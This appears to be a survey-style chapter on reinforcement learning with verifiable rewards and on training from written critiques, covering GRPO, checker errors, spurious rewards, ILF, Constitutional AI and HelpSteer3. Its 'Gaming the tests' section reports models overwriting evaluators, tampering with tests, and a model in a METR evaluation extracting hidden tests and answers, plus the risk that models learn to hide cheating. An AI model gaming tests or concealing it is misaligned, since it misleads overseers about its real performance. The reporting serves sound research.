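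DeepSeek used no learned reward model on final answers or single steps in reasoning tasks. The team had found that policies learn to exploit such models in large-scale training, and that retraining the reward models takes computing power and complicates the process. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step, so the programs scored about 5.3 million answers. For R1, the finished model, DeepSeek used reward models on general requests such as writing. It limited the preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because using them for more steps could lead to reward hacking.

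On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for secondary-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%, well above the average human competitor. The model also began to write much longer answers, check its work and try alternative approaches, although no rule directly rewarded this. Part of the improvement came suddenly at step 8,200, when the team doubled the maximum length of an answer. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek therefore added a reward for the share of words in the right language, which slightly lowered performance.

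These results are now dated. RLVR now underpins most open reasoning models, according to *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), and evaluators have moved on to much longer tasks. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 11 hours, though the figure depends heavily on how METR counts cheating.

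### The group-relative update

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO, which does without the value network that PPO needs. The policy writes a group of G answers to the same question, and answer i, with reward rᵢ, gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

where m is the mean of the group's rewards and s is their standard deviation. Suppose the policy writes eight answers and two are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage.

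The subtracted mean serves as a baseline, like those used with REINFORCE. Dividing by the standard deviation gives unusual results more weight, as the table shows.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

As with Leave-One-Out, if all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing. The standard deviation is also zero, so programs usually add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. A variant called DAPO discards such groups, and another, Dr. GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) propose using written critiques to help the policy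 produce a correct answer to add to the group.

GRPO also caps each change, as PPO does. If ρ is a token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer, training maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where clip keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, a token in a correct answer gains nothing more once it is 1.2 times as likely as before. A separate penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model. DeepSeek replaced that reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the policy could still move a long way over the whole run.

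### What people decide in advance

A program scores the answers during this training, but people choose the problems, supply the reference answers, write the tests and specify the format. Their mistakes cause errors in the reward. Gupta and Joshi cite one study that found annotation errors in 62% of a sample of database-query problems, and another that found wrong reference solutions for 11% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard programming benchmark.

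Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *TinyV* that developers often leave problems out of training when a program can't easily check the answers, such as answers that contain words. They found that models trained only on problems with easily checked answers did poorly on the harder-to-check ones.

Developers also choose to have the program check only the final answer. If a model working out 17 × 24 writes 7 × 24 = 158 and then 240 + 158 = 408, its two mistakes cancel out and it earns the full reward. When there is no reference answer, developers can have a model grade answers against a rubric, but this reintroduces a judge that can make mistakes.

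### How often checkers are wrong

A checker can reject a correct answer because of its form. A program that compares text may not treat 0.5 as equal to 1/2, or 180 minutes as equal to 3 hours. A checker can also accept a wrong answer, for example when faulty code happens to pass every test.

Checkers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used checkers on answers from a strong reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest set. On general science questions, they accepted less than 60% of the correct answers. The checkers missed a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, because those models solved problems with more complicated answers.

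Xu and colleagues examined 226,000 answers that a checker called Prime Verifier had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of the rejected answers were correct, and a manual review of 200 of these found that the models had misjudged only one. The most common causes of the wrong rejections were words in the answer, formatting and notation.

Small changes to a checker's settings can greatly affect which answers it accepts. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten correct answers. The audit also found a checker that accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more.

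Tests for code more often accept wrong answers, because a few cases cannot cover everything a program might do. When researchers gave HumanEval 80 times as many tests, models' measured success rates fell by as much as 28.9%. Tests written by language models can also reject correct answers. In one audit, 61.9% of such tests wrongly rejected the reference solution.

### What checker errors do to training

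In the earlier group of eight answers, two were correct. If the checker wrongly rejects one of them, the other gets +2.65, while the rejected one gets −0.38 and becomes less likely. If the checker rejects both, the policy learns nothing from the group. Xu and colleagues saw this early in training, when Prime Verifier marked every answer wrong for 50% of the problems, although only 35% had no correct answer.

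Random errors mostly weaken the signal without reversing it. Let ρ₊ be the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts and ρ₋ the share of correct answers that it rejects. The average reward for a correct answer then exceeds that for a wrong one by

$$J = 1 - \rho_+ - \rho_-$$

A checker that accepts 86% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones has a J of 0.85 (0.86 − 0.01), so correct answers still earn more reward on average. At J = 0 the reward carries no information about correctness, and below 0 wrong answers earn more on average.

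In one study from Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, against 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, so J alone does not predict the outcome.

Correcting wrong rejections can raise the trained policy's score. When Huang, Zeng and colleagues had a small language model recheck every answer that the rules had rejected, the policy's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 55.0% to 57.3%, but training took 25.7% longer. They then fine-tuned the small model to check more accurately, but the policy learned to exploit its errors, and the best score was only 55.6%. Some checking models approved answers that consisted of empty characters or garbled text. These results support DeepSeek's decision to avoid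 learned reward models. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) instead uses a small model to estimate how often the rules reject correct answers, then corrects the policy's updates for that rate.

An error that the policy can trigger at will does far more damage. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers altered a checker to accept any answer containing the word "python". The trained policy solved only 0.6% of the problems, compared with 85.6% when the checker was sound. If only one answer in a group of eight wrong answers contained the word, it would get an advantage of +2.65, so the policy quickly learned to write the word. When a similar flaw worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it.

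Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether the policy can reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs. Their evidence is narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

### Whether training adds new solutions

A higher score after training could mean that the model has learned to solve new problems, or that it more reliably finds solutions it could already produce. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate these possibilities with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is

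$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time therefore has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. The table uses invented success rates for two problems to show how training could raise the score for one attempt and lower it for 256.

| | Problem A, per attempt | Problem B, per attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 96% |
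| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found that trained open models did better than their base models with one attempt at problems in mathematics, code and questions about images, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version with 128 attempts at each. The base models could already produce the solutions that the trained models wrote. Six training algorithms gave similar results. Training a model to imitate a stronger one did add new solutions.

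A model could also reach a correct number by luck, which becomes more likely with many attempts. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the answers to the hardest solved problems in GSM8K. The base model had solved 25 of these, with at least one sound solution to 24, so lucky guesses do not explain its success. The trained model had also solved 25, with at least one sound solution to 23.

Later work partly disagrees about what training adds. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The trained model solved some of them, but as training continued, it failed a growing number of others that it could once solve. The total number of solved problems can therefore stay flat or fall even when the model solves new ones. Restricting training to the hardest problems raised pass@256 above the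 base model's level on difficult benchmarks.

However, a model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. If its chance of success is 0.1% per attempt, it will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time, yet solve the problem at least once in about a quarter of new batches of 256, without any further training. Some of the apparent gains from training may be due to this kind of chance.

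*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) offers a plausible explanation for the losses. It argues that they fall mainly on borderline problems, which the base model rarely solves. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 16 attempts have an 85% chance of all failing, and the policy may settle on a wrong approach before a correct one appears.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) goes further, proving that once a model's strategies have specialised in different problems, any update that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on some problem. But the proof assumes that training only reweights strategies the base model already has, so it cannot show whether real training creates new ones. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined the internals of trained models and found changes in which outputs they favoured, but not in how they represented arithmetic errors.

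Longer training might change this result, and Yue and colleagues call for it. One of the coding models they tested had trained for only 832 steps, while R1-Zero trained for 10,400. More steps alone may not be enough, since the study of overtraining found that losses grew as training continued. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that the order of the problems matters, and that a suitable curriculum can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model.

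How much the dispute matters in practice depends on how people use the model. Someone who asks a question once benefits from a higher pass@1, even if the base model could have found the answer in 200 attempts. A high pass@k is useful mainly when a program can pick out the correct attempt, as good tests can for code.

### Gains from random rewards

If training mostly brings out solutions the model can already produce, it may not need accurate rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, which was 49.4% before training.

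| An answer earned a reward if | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| It was correct | 29.1 |
| It matched the model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| It matched a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip came up heads | 21.4 |
| It contained an answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random and wrong rewards rarely helped models from the Llama and OLMo families, and sometimes made them worse. Even with Qwen, the advantage of correct rewards was much clearer on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's training data ended. The other rewards changed accuracy on it by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

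Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. During training, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%. If each style of answer stayed as accurate as before, using code in every answer would have raised accuracy by only 11.5 points, to 60.9%, so the change in style would explain only about half of the 21.4-point gain.

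Random rewards should push an answer up as often as down, so it is also puzzling that they changed the model in a consistent direction. In a revised version from February 2026, Shao and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's cap. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach its upper limit of 1.08, but its lower limit of 0.72 still protects it from large decreases. A token with a probability of 0.1 can reach both its limits, 0.12 and 0.08. Over many random updates, the cap therefore favours whatever the model was already likely to write.

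*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this account, arguing that capped updates under random rewards mainly change the policy's entropy, which is how widely it spreads probability over tokens. According to Gupta and Joshi, the paper also argues that the cap's bias is too small to teach a model anything, and reports gains outside the Qwen family. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that misleading rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of task even though the model almost never reasoned in code, so code reasoning cannot be the whole explanation.

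Another possibility is that Qwen had already seen the test. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), researchers gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems exactly, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On problems it could not have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to particular layers that switch the model from reasoning to recalling answers.

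*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) isolates the role of the model. Two versions of OLMo-2, saved at different points in its original training, learned from the same answers and random rewards. With one set of answers, one version gained 4.5 points and the other 0.6. With another set, the gains were 13.7 and 2.9. Rewards that correct answers received by chance cannot explain the difference, because both versions received the same ones.

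The reported gains may also be too large. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several papers, including the one by Shao and colleagues, understated how well the models performed before training. *Spurious Rewards*, a review by the chip company Graphcore, puts Qwen's starting score at 64.3% instead of 49.4%. If the final scores are right, random rewards added about 6.5 points and correct rewards about 14.2.

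The mechanism remains unsettled. Correct rewards did best wherever the researchers could rule out memorised problems, so these experiments do not show that correctness is unimportant. However, a gain by a Qwen model on an old benchmark is weak evidence for a new kind of reward unless a random reward fails to produce the same gain.

### Gaming the tests

Tests encourage reward hacking when a program can pass them without solving the problem. Suppose a model has to write a function that multiplies two numbers, and the only tests are 17 × 24 and 3 × 5. A function that returns 408 for the first and 15 for the second earns the full reward without multiplying anything.

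Training with incomplete tests does not always teach a policy to seek out their gaps. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, such tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points but the score on new problems by only 0.20. The policy had benefited from the gaps, but the number of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 steps.

The risk is greater if the policy can change the test program itself. In one experiment, a small model called Phi-4-mini tried to hack its evaluator, failed, and went back to ordinary solutions. It later learned to overwrite the evaluator in 99.9% of attempts, and correctly solved only 1.2% of the problems. The researchers then reduced the advantage of attempts whose internal activity resembled a shortcut. Hacking fell to 24.9% of attempts, and correct solutions rose to 12.0%.

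Models can also learn from examples to tamper with tests. In another experiment, two of eight models learned this through reinforcement learning alone. When six models first imitated solutions of which only 1.2% contained tampering, two began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Keeping only the examples that truly solved the problem removed the inherited habit. Developers can also protect the test program, which reduced exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% in an evaluation of agents that use tools, without lowering the success rate.

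These training experiments used fairly small models and simple tasks. In June 2026, METR evaluated a far more capable model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not train it. METR gave the model software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half of the time. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

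| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | About 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measure. The lowest figure has a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours, and excluding the cheating attempts left several long tasks with no data. METR also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

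The evaluation shows how much a passing result can depend on whether someone checks how the model passed. A training reward based only on the tests would have counted these attempts as successes and made similar ones more likely. However, the evaluation does not show that rule-based rewards taught GPT-5.6 Sol to cheat.

If a developer punishes the cheating it detects, the model may learn to hide it. METR approved of OpenAI's policy of not training against the model's written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on the model to conceal its intentions. METR says it could become more concerned if future models appeared to cheat much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

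## Training on answers revised after a critique

A program can check a sum or run code, but judging whether a summary leaves out the point of a story takes a reader, who can also write down what is missing. REINFORCE needs a number, so it cannot use this comment directly. The simplest way to learn from the comment is to have a language model use it to revise the answer, then train on the revision as if it were a correct example. This is ordinary imitation learning, but the person who writes the critique does not have to write a better answer.

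### From a critique to a training example

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, call this method imitation learning from language feedback (ILF). They used it to summarise posts from the discussion website Reddit, in five steps:

1. A model writes a summary of a post.
2. A person writes a critique of the summary's most important flaw.
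3. A language model reads the post, the summary and the critique, and writes five revisions.
4. A language model picks the revision that best follows the critique.
5. Training makes the model more likely to write that revision when it sees only the post.

The trained model can then summarise new posts for people to criticise, and the cycle starts again.

For the fourth step, the researchers ask a language model whether the new summary incorporates the feedback. The score compares the probabilities it gives to the two possible answers:

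$$R = \frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes}) + p(\text{no})}$$

They average the score over five wordings of the question, because a language model's answer can depend on the exact wording.

Keeping only the best revision is a special case of a more general rule. Ideally, the model would write each possible summary with a probability proportional to exp(βR), where a larger β favours good summaries more strongly. Nobody can list every possible summary, so the method samples a few revisions and gives revision i the weight

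$$w_i = \frac{e^{\beta R_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta R_j}}$$

This assumes that all the revisions were equally likely to be generated, which is only roughly true. If three revisions score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, a β of 5 gives them weights of 69%, 25% and 6%. As β grows, the weight of the best revision approaches 100%, which in the limit is the same as training on that revision alone.

### What 5,000 critiques achieved

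The method needs a model that can follow a critique. In a preliminary test, the researchers asked versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to remove up to three named offensive words from a sentence and leave the rest unchanged. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.2% for a version with 6.7 billion. The researchers therefore used only the largest models for summaries.

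In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 on revisions based on just 100 critiques. The researchers wrote the critiques and judged the model's summaries themselves. 51% of the time, they preferred its summaries to those that Reddit users had written of their own posts, though the Reddit summaries were a weak standard.

For the 2023 study, 31 hired annotators provided data on 5,000 posts. For each post, one annotator chose the better of two summaries, criticised a third and wrote an ideal summary. Evaluators preferred these new human summaries to the Reddit ones 72% of the time. The table shows how often they preferred each model's summaries to the new human ones, with ties counting as half a win. The two columns come from separate evaluations, so figures are comparable only within a column.

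| Training data or method | First evaluation | Second evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| None (the model that wrote the first summaries) | 22.5% | – |
| Unrevised summaries | 27.3% | – |
| Human summaries | 28.9% | 35.4% |
| Revised summaries (ILF) | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Preferences, used to pick the best of 64 summaries | Above all the others | 45.1% |
| ILF, then preferences to pick the best of 64 | – | 50.8% |

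Training on revised summaries instead of unrevised ones added 4 points. ILF and training on human summaries seem to have worked about equally well. Scheurer and colleagues report that ILF did better, but its lead was 2.4 points in one evaluation and 0.6 in the other, with standard errors of 1.7 to 1.8 on each figure. The similar results are surprising because the human summaries were better than the revisions. One likely reason is that GPT-3 already gave the revisions a higher probability than the human summaries, so the revisions were easier to learn.

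The gain also required many critiques. With only 100, ILF scored 19.6%, less than the model that had written the first summaries.

Preferences did better than critiques, but the preference method had the advantage of writing 64 summaries of each post and using a reward model to choose one, while ILF alone wrote a single summary. Combining the two methods did best, which suggests that the system learned different things from critiques and preferences. Annotators took an average of 62 seconds to compare two summaries, 183 to write a critique and 196 to write an ideal summary, so for texts this short, writing a critique saves little time over writing the answer.

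The benefit of repeating the cycle is uncertain. A model trained further after each of three rounds of 100 critiques won 50.9% of comparisons against one trained on 300 revisions from the first round. When the researchers instead trained GPT-3 from scratch on the revisions from all three rounds, it won 55.6%. They suspect that continued training made the model forget what it had learned in earlier rounds, but training from scratch did not help after two rounds.

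### Constitutional AI

People wrote all the critiques for ILF. In *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a team at Anthropic had a model criticise its own answers against written principles. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The model is then prompted to identify anything harmful or illegal in its answer, and it writes that hacking the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. A second prompt has it rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the revised answer advises against hacking.

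The researchers wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each revision. They collected 182,831 prompts likely to provoke harmful answers. People wrote 42,496 of these, and a model wrote the rest. The model revised its answer to each prompt four times, which produced about 730,000 revisions. A pre-trained model then learned to imitate these revisions, along with helpful answers to 135,296 ordinary requests.

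Crowdworkers judged the resulting model less harmful than one trained only on preferences about helpfulness, but more harmful than one trained on human preferences about both helpfulness and harm. They judged it less helpful than either. Bai and colleagues used it mainly as a starting point for reinforcement learning, with a model's preferences between answers as feedback on harm. This second stage reduced harm much further.

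Small models produced more harmful revisions when asked to revise without first writing a critique, but large models did about as well either way. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. The revision prompt also described what to remove, so the model could improve its answer without a sound critique.

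### HelpSteer3

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) returned to human critiques in *HelpSteer3*, on a larger scale and for many kinds of request. More than 7,000 people wrote comments of two to ten sentences on chatbots' answers. Other people then edited some of the answers to follow the comments. For example, if a comment noted that a script worked only on Unix systems, an editor might add a version for Windows. The data includes comments on 81,642 answers and edits of 14,461.

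The Nvidia team used the comments to train a feedback model and the edits to train an editing model, both starting from Llama 3.3 70B. When a chatbot drafts an answer, the feedback model writes ten comments on it. The system discards any that call the answer perfect and passes up to three of the others to the editing model.

In a larger version, a chatbot called Nemotron wrote eight drafts, and the editing model received up to 16 useful comments on each. A reward model chose the best edited answer. The team then trained three chatbots to imitate the chosen answers to about 22,000 prompts. The table gives scores on Arena Hard, an automatic benchmark of difficult requests.

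| Chatbot | Alone | With comments and editing | Trained on edited answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3 | – | 55.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.4 | 74.8 | 88.8 |
| Nemotron 70B | 85.0 | 87.0 | 88.4 |

The two Llama models show the largest gains in the last column partly because they were also learning to imitate Nemotron, which was stronger to begin with. Nemotron's gain of 3.4 points is a better measure of revision's effect, although it also includes the effect of choosing among eight drafts. Answers also grew longer after training. On another benchmark, the 8B model's answers became more than two and a half times as long.

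The larger system itself scored 91.0, or 92.7 when a newer model chose the final answer. Choosing the best of 16 unedited drafts took a similar amount of compute and scored 88.5. In a small human evaluation, the larger system's answer was better than Nemotron's on 16 of 44 prompts and worse on 7, with no clear difference on the other 21.

To test whether the comments mattered, Wang and colleagues trained an editing model on the same edits without the comments. On Arena Hard, this model's edits lowered Nemotron's score from 85.0 to 84.5, while edits from the equivalent model with comments raised it to 86.4. On AlpacaEval, which has easier prompts, the version without comments did better, scoring 67.4 against 64.4. Comments may therefore help mainly with hard requests, though the differences on Arena Hard are close to the margin of error.

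### Revising without training

Nvidia's system can improve a chatbot's answer without changing the chatbot's weights. Two well-known methods from 2023 do this even more simply. In Self-Refine, a model writes an answer, criticises it and revises it. In Reflexion, an agent stores its written reflections on an attempt and rereads them when it tries again. Tayal and colleagues report that Reflexion solved 91% of the problems in the HumanEval programming benchmark. Storing reflections lets the agent keep what it learned, but a mistaken one can mislead it in later attempts.

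*Self-Refine* argued that the quality of the critique is crucial. *Let Me Teach You* (Borges, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) points out that *Self-Refine* compared only specific, actionable critiques, generic critiques and no critique. Evidence from human learners also suggests caution, since a 1996 review found that feedback harmed performance in 38% of the cases it analysed.

A model that lacks outside information may be unable to write a useful critique. If it believes that 7 × 24 is 158, it will probably accept that figure when it checks its work. Tayal and colleagues cite 2024 papers by Jie Huang and others and by Ryo Kamoi and others as evidence that self-correction gets worse when the critic has the same blind spots as the writer. Smaller models find self-correction especially difficult. A separately trained critic, test results, error messages or search results can help. Even then,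 a model may recognize that its program failed but blame the wrong line.

Newer results are mostly similar. When Wang and colleagues had Nemotron comment on and edit its own answers, its AlpacaEval score rose from 57.6 to 64.6, but its Arena Hard score fell from 85.0 to 84.6 and its answers became 63% longer. In the *Seq@K* trials, critiques helped little more than a plain retry unless the critic had the grading rubric. Tayal and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which having several copies of a model criticise one another did not consistently beat simpler methods with a single agent.

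These results concern models that researchers prompted to correct themselves, and training can produce different ones. DeepSeek's R1-Zero began to check its own work while learning from a program that graded its answers, and it could later do so without that outside feedback.

### Ignored, mistaken and lost critiques

A revision can improve an answer without fixing the flaw that the critique identified. Scheurer and colleagues had people check whether summaries dealt with the most important point in the critique.

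| Summary | Deals with the main point |
|---|---|
| Revision written without the critique | 30.8% |
| Revision written with the critique, chosen at random | 49.6% |
| Revision written with the critique, best of five | 57.4% |
| Human summary written without the critique | 74.0% |

More than four in ten of the selected revisions therefore left the main flaw in place. The model that selected them did only slightly better than chance. Its choice beat a random revision 56% of the time, while the longest revision did so 65% of the time. Length probably helped because 77% of the critiques were about how well the summary covered the post. A reward model trained on the 5,000 preferences won 63% of the time, so using a model trained to choose is one remedy. The 2022 version of the method chose the revision most similar in meaning to the critique, but this did no better than chance on the more varied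 critiques of 2023.

After learning to imitate human edits, Nvidia's editing model returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the comments described clear problems. People usually keep most of an answer when they edit it, so a model that copies the original predicts most of the words correctly. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a reward model to score good edits above both unchanged answers and edits that didn't address the comments. Reinforcement learning with this reward stopped the copying but raised the Arena Hard score only from 86.4 to 87.0.

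The opposite fault is to follow a critique that is wrong. ILF's selection step encourages this because it scores a revision on whether it follows the critique, not on whether it is correct. If a critic wrongly says that 7 × 24 is 178, the step will most likely select a revision that uses that figure, and training on it makes the model more likely to repeat the error.

Developers can remove bad critiques before using them. For HelpSteer3, three to five people commented on each answer, and the team kept the three whose overall verdicts agreed most, because it had found that a commenter who disagreed with all the others was usually mistaken. This filter cannot remove an error that most commenters share. Where a program can check the final answer, developers can instead discard every revision that fails, as the STaR method does with a model's worked solutions. Tayal and colleagues also propose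 that agents track where feedback came from and how far to trust it, but this remains a suggestion.

The last problem is that ILF discards the critique before training. For the faulty sum, the training example would contain only the question and a correct calculation ending in 408, with nothing to mark 158 as the mistake or explain how to find it. To keep this information, Scheurer and colleagues trained a model to write the critique first and then the revision. Its summaries won only 26.1% of comparisons with human summaries, against 36.0% for a model trained on revisions alone. They suggest that writing both was too hard for the model, or that it needed more data or better settings.

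Later methods avoid making the model write the critique. ALT (2024) supplies it in the input during training. HelpSteer3 trains one model to write comments and another to apply them. Other methods keep using the critique during reinforcement learning, where the policy can also learn from its own failed attempts.

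## Using critiques inside reinforcement learning

Imitation learning from language feedback trains only on the revised answer, while reinforcement learning can also learn from the failed one. But GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group, so it learns nothing from a question if every answer is wrong. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 use critiques to address this problem. A model that has failed a question eight times may solve it after reading a critique of what went wrong, which gives the algorithm a correct answer to reward. However, users rarely supply a critique and want a good answer the first time, so training must also improve the answers the model gives without one.

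### Two answers and two rewards

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) call their set-up RLTF in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. The policy reads a question, x₀, and writes a first answer, y₀. Another model writes a critique, c₀. A program joins the question, answer and critique into a new prompt, x₁, from which the policy writes a second answer, y₁. Each answer gets a reward between 0 and 1 for how well it answers the original question. The episode ends after the first answer if that answer is correct.

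The obvious objective is the expected sum of the two rewards:

$$J = \mathbb{E}[r_0 + r_1]$$

GRPO can maximise this sum, but the policy may learn to repair its answers after a critique without improving its first answers. Song and colleagues therefore tried two options for an additional objective.

Self-distillation uses the second answer as a lesson for the first. Its update is

$$\left[R(x_0,y_1) - b_0\right]\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x_0)$$

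The policy wrote y₁ after reading the critique, but the update changes the probability of writing y₁ from the question alone. The baseline b₀ is the average reward of the first answers to that question. A more common baseline, the average reward of the second answers, fails when critiques work well. If each second answer has a 90% chance of being right, all eight in a group will be right 43% of the time. Every advantage is then zero, even if all the first answers were wrong. With b₀, the policy keeps learning until its first answers are right too.

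Because y₁ was sampled from x₁, which includes the critique, an unbiased update for x₀ would also include the factor π(y₁ | x₀)/π(y₁ | x₁). This factor is a product over all the tokens, so it varies enormously. If each token in a 200-token answer is 5% less likely without the critique, the factor is about 0.00004. Song and colleagues leave it out and accept some bias. In their tests, this worked better than including the factor but limiting its range, and better than imitating only the correct second answers.

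Feedback modelling instead trains the policy to predict the critique from the question and the answer:

$$\ell = -\log \pi_\theta(c \mid x, y)$$

Training maximises J − λℓ, where λ sets the weight of the prediction task. A policy that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts rarely earns a reward, but it can learn from the critique of every failed attempt. Song and colleagues prove, for a simplified policy and a fixed collection of attempts, that predicting critiques can train parts of the model's internal representation that rare rewards barely affect. The policy can later use this skill to criticise and revise its own answers. On logic puzzles and mathematics, this raised accuracy further, though the gains levelled off after a few rounds.

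### Gains over reward alone

The policy was Llama-3.1-8B, and the critiques came from Qwen3-235B, which has about 30 times as many parameters. The table shows the quality of first answers, which the policy wrote without a critique. "GRPO, two answers" maximises J alone.

| Task | Before training | GRPO, one answer | GRPO, two answers | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
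| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix (puzzle) | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path (puzzle) | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500, trained on DeepMath | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| AIME 2024, trained on DAPO | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| LitBench stories, out of 10 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

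On two of the three puzzles, adding critiques to GRPO did not improve first answers, while the added objectives more than doubled their accuracy. On the third, Binary Matrix, two-answer GRPO did almost as well as the new methods. The gains in mathematics were much smaller. AIME has 30 problems, so a gain of three percentage points is about one more problem solved. The puzzles suit the method because the test problems closely resemble the training problems. Song and colleagues also describe cases where reward alone left the policy stuck, for instance answering that every problem was impossible, until a critique pointed out the mistake.

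One experiment tested whether the wording of the critiques mattered by replacing each one with a sentence that said only whether the previous answer was correct. Self-distillation did much worse on Knights and Knaves and on MATH-500 with these replacements, so the benefit does not come only from having a second try.

### Adding revisions to the group

In *Critique-GRPO*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started with a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had stopped improving under ordinary rewards and still failed 29% of its training questions on all four attempts. The model corrected itself on 7% of these questions when told only that its answer was wrong. Also giving it the correct final answer did not help, even though it could have copied that answer. When given a step-by-step critique written by a model, it solved 55% of these questions.

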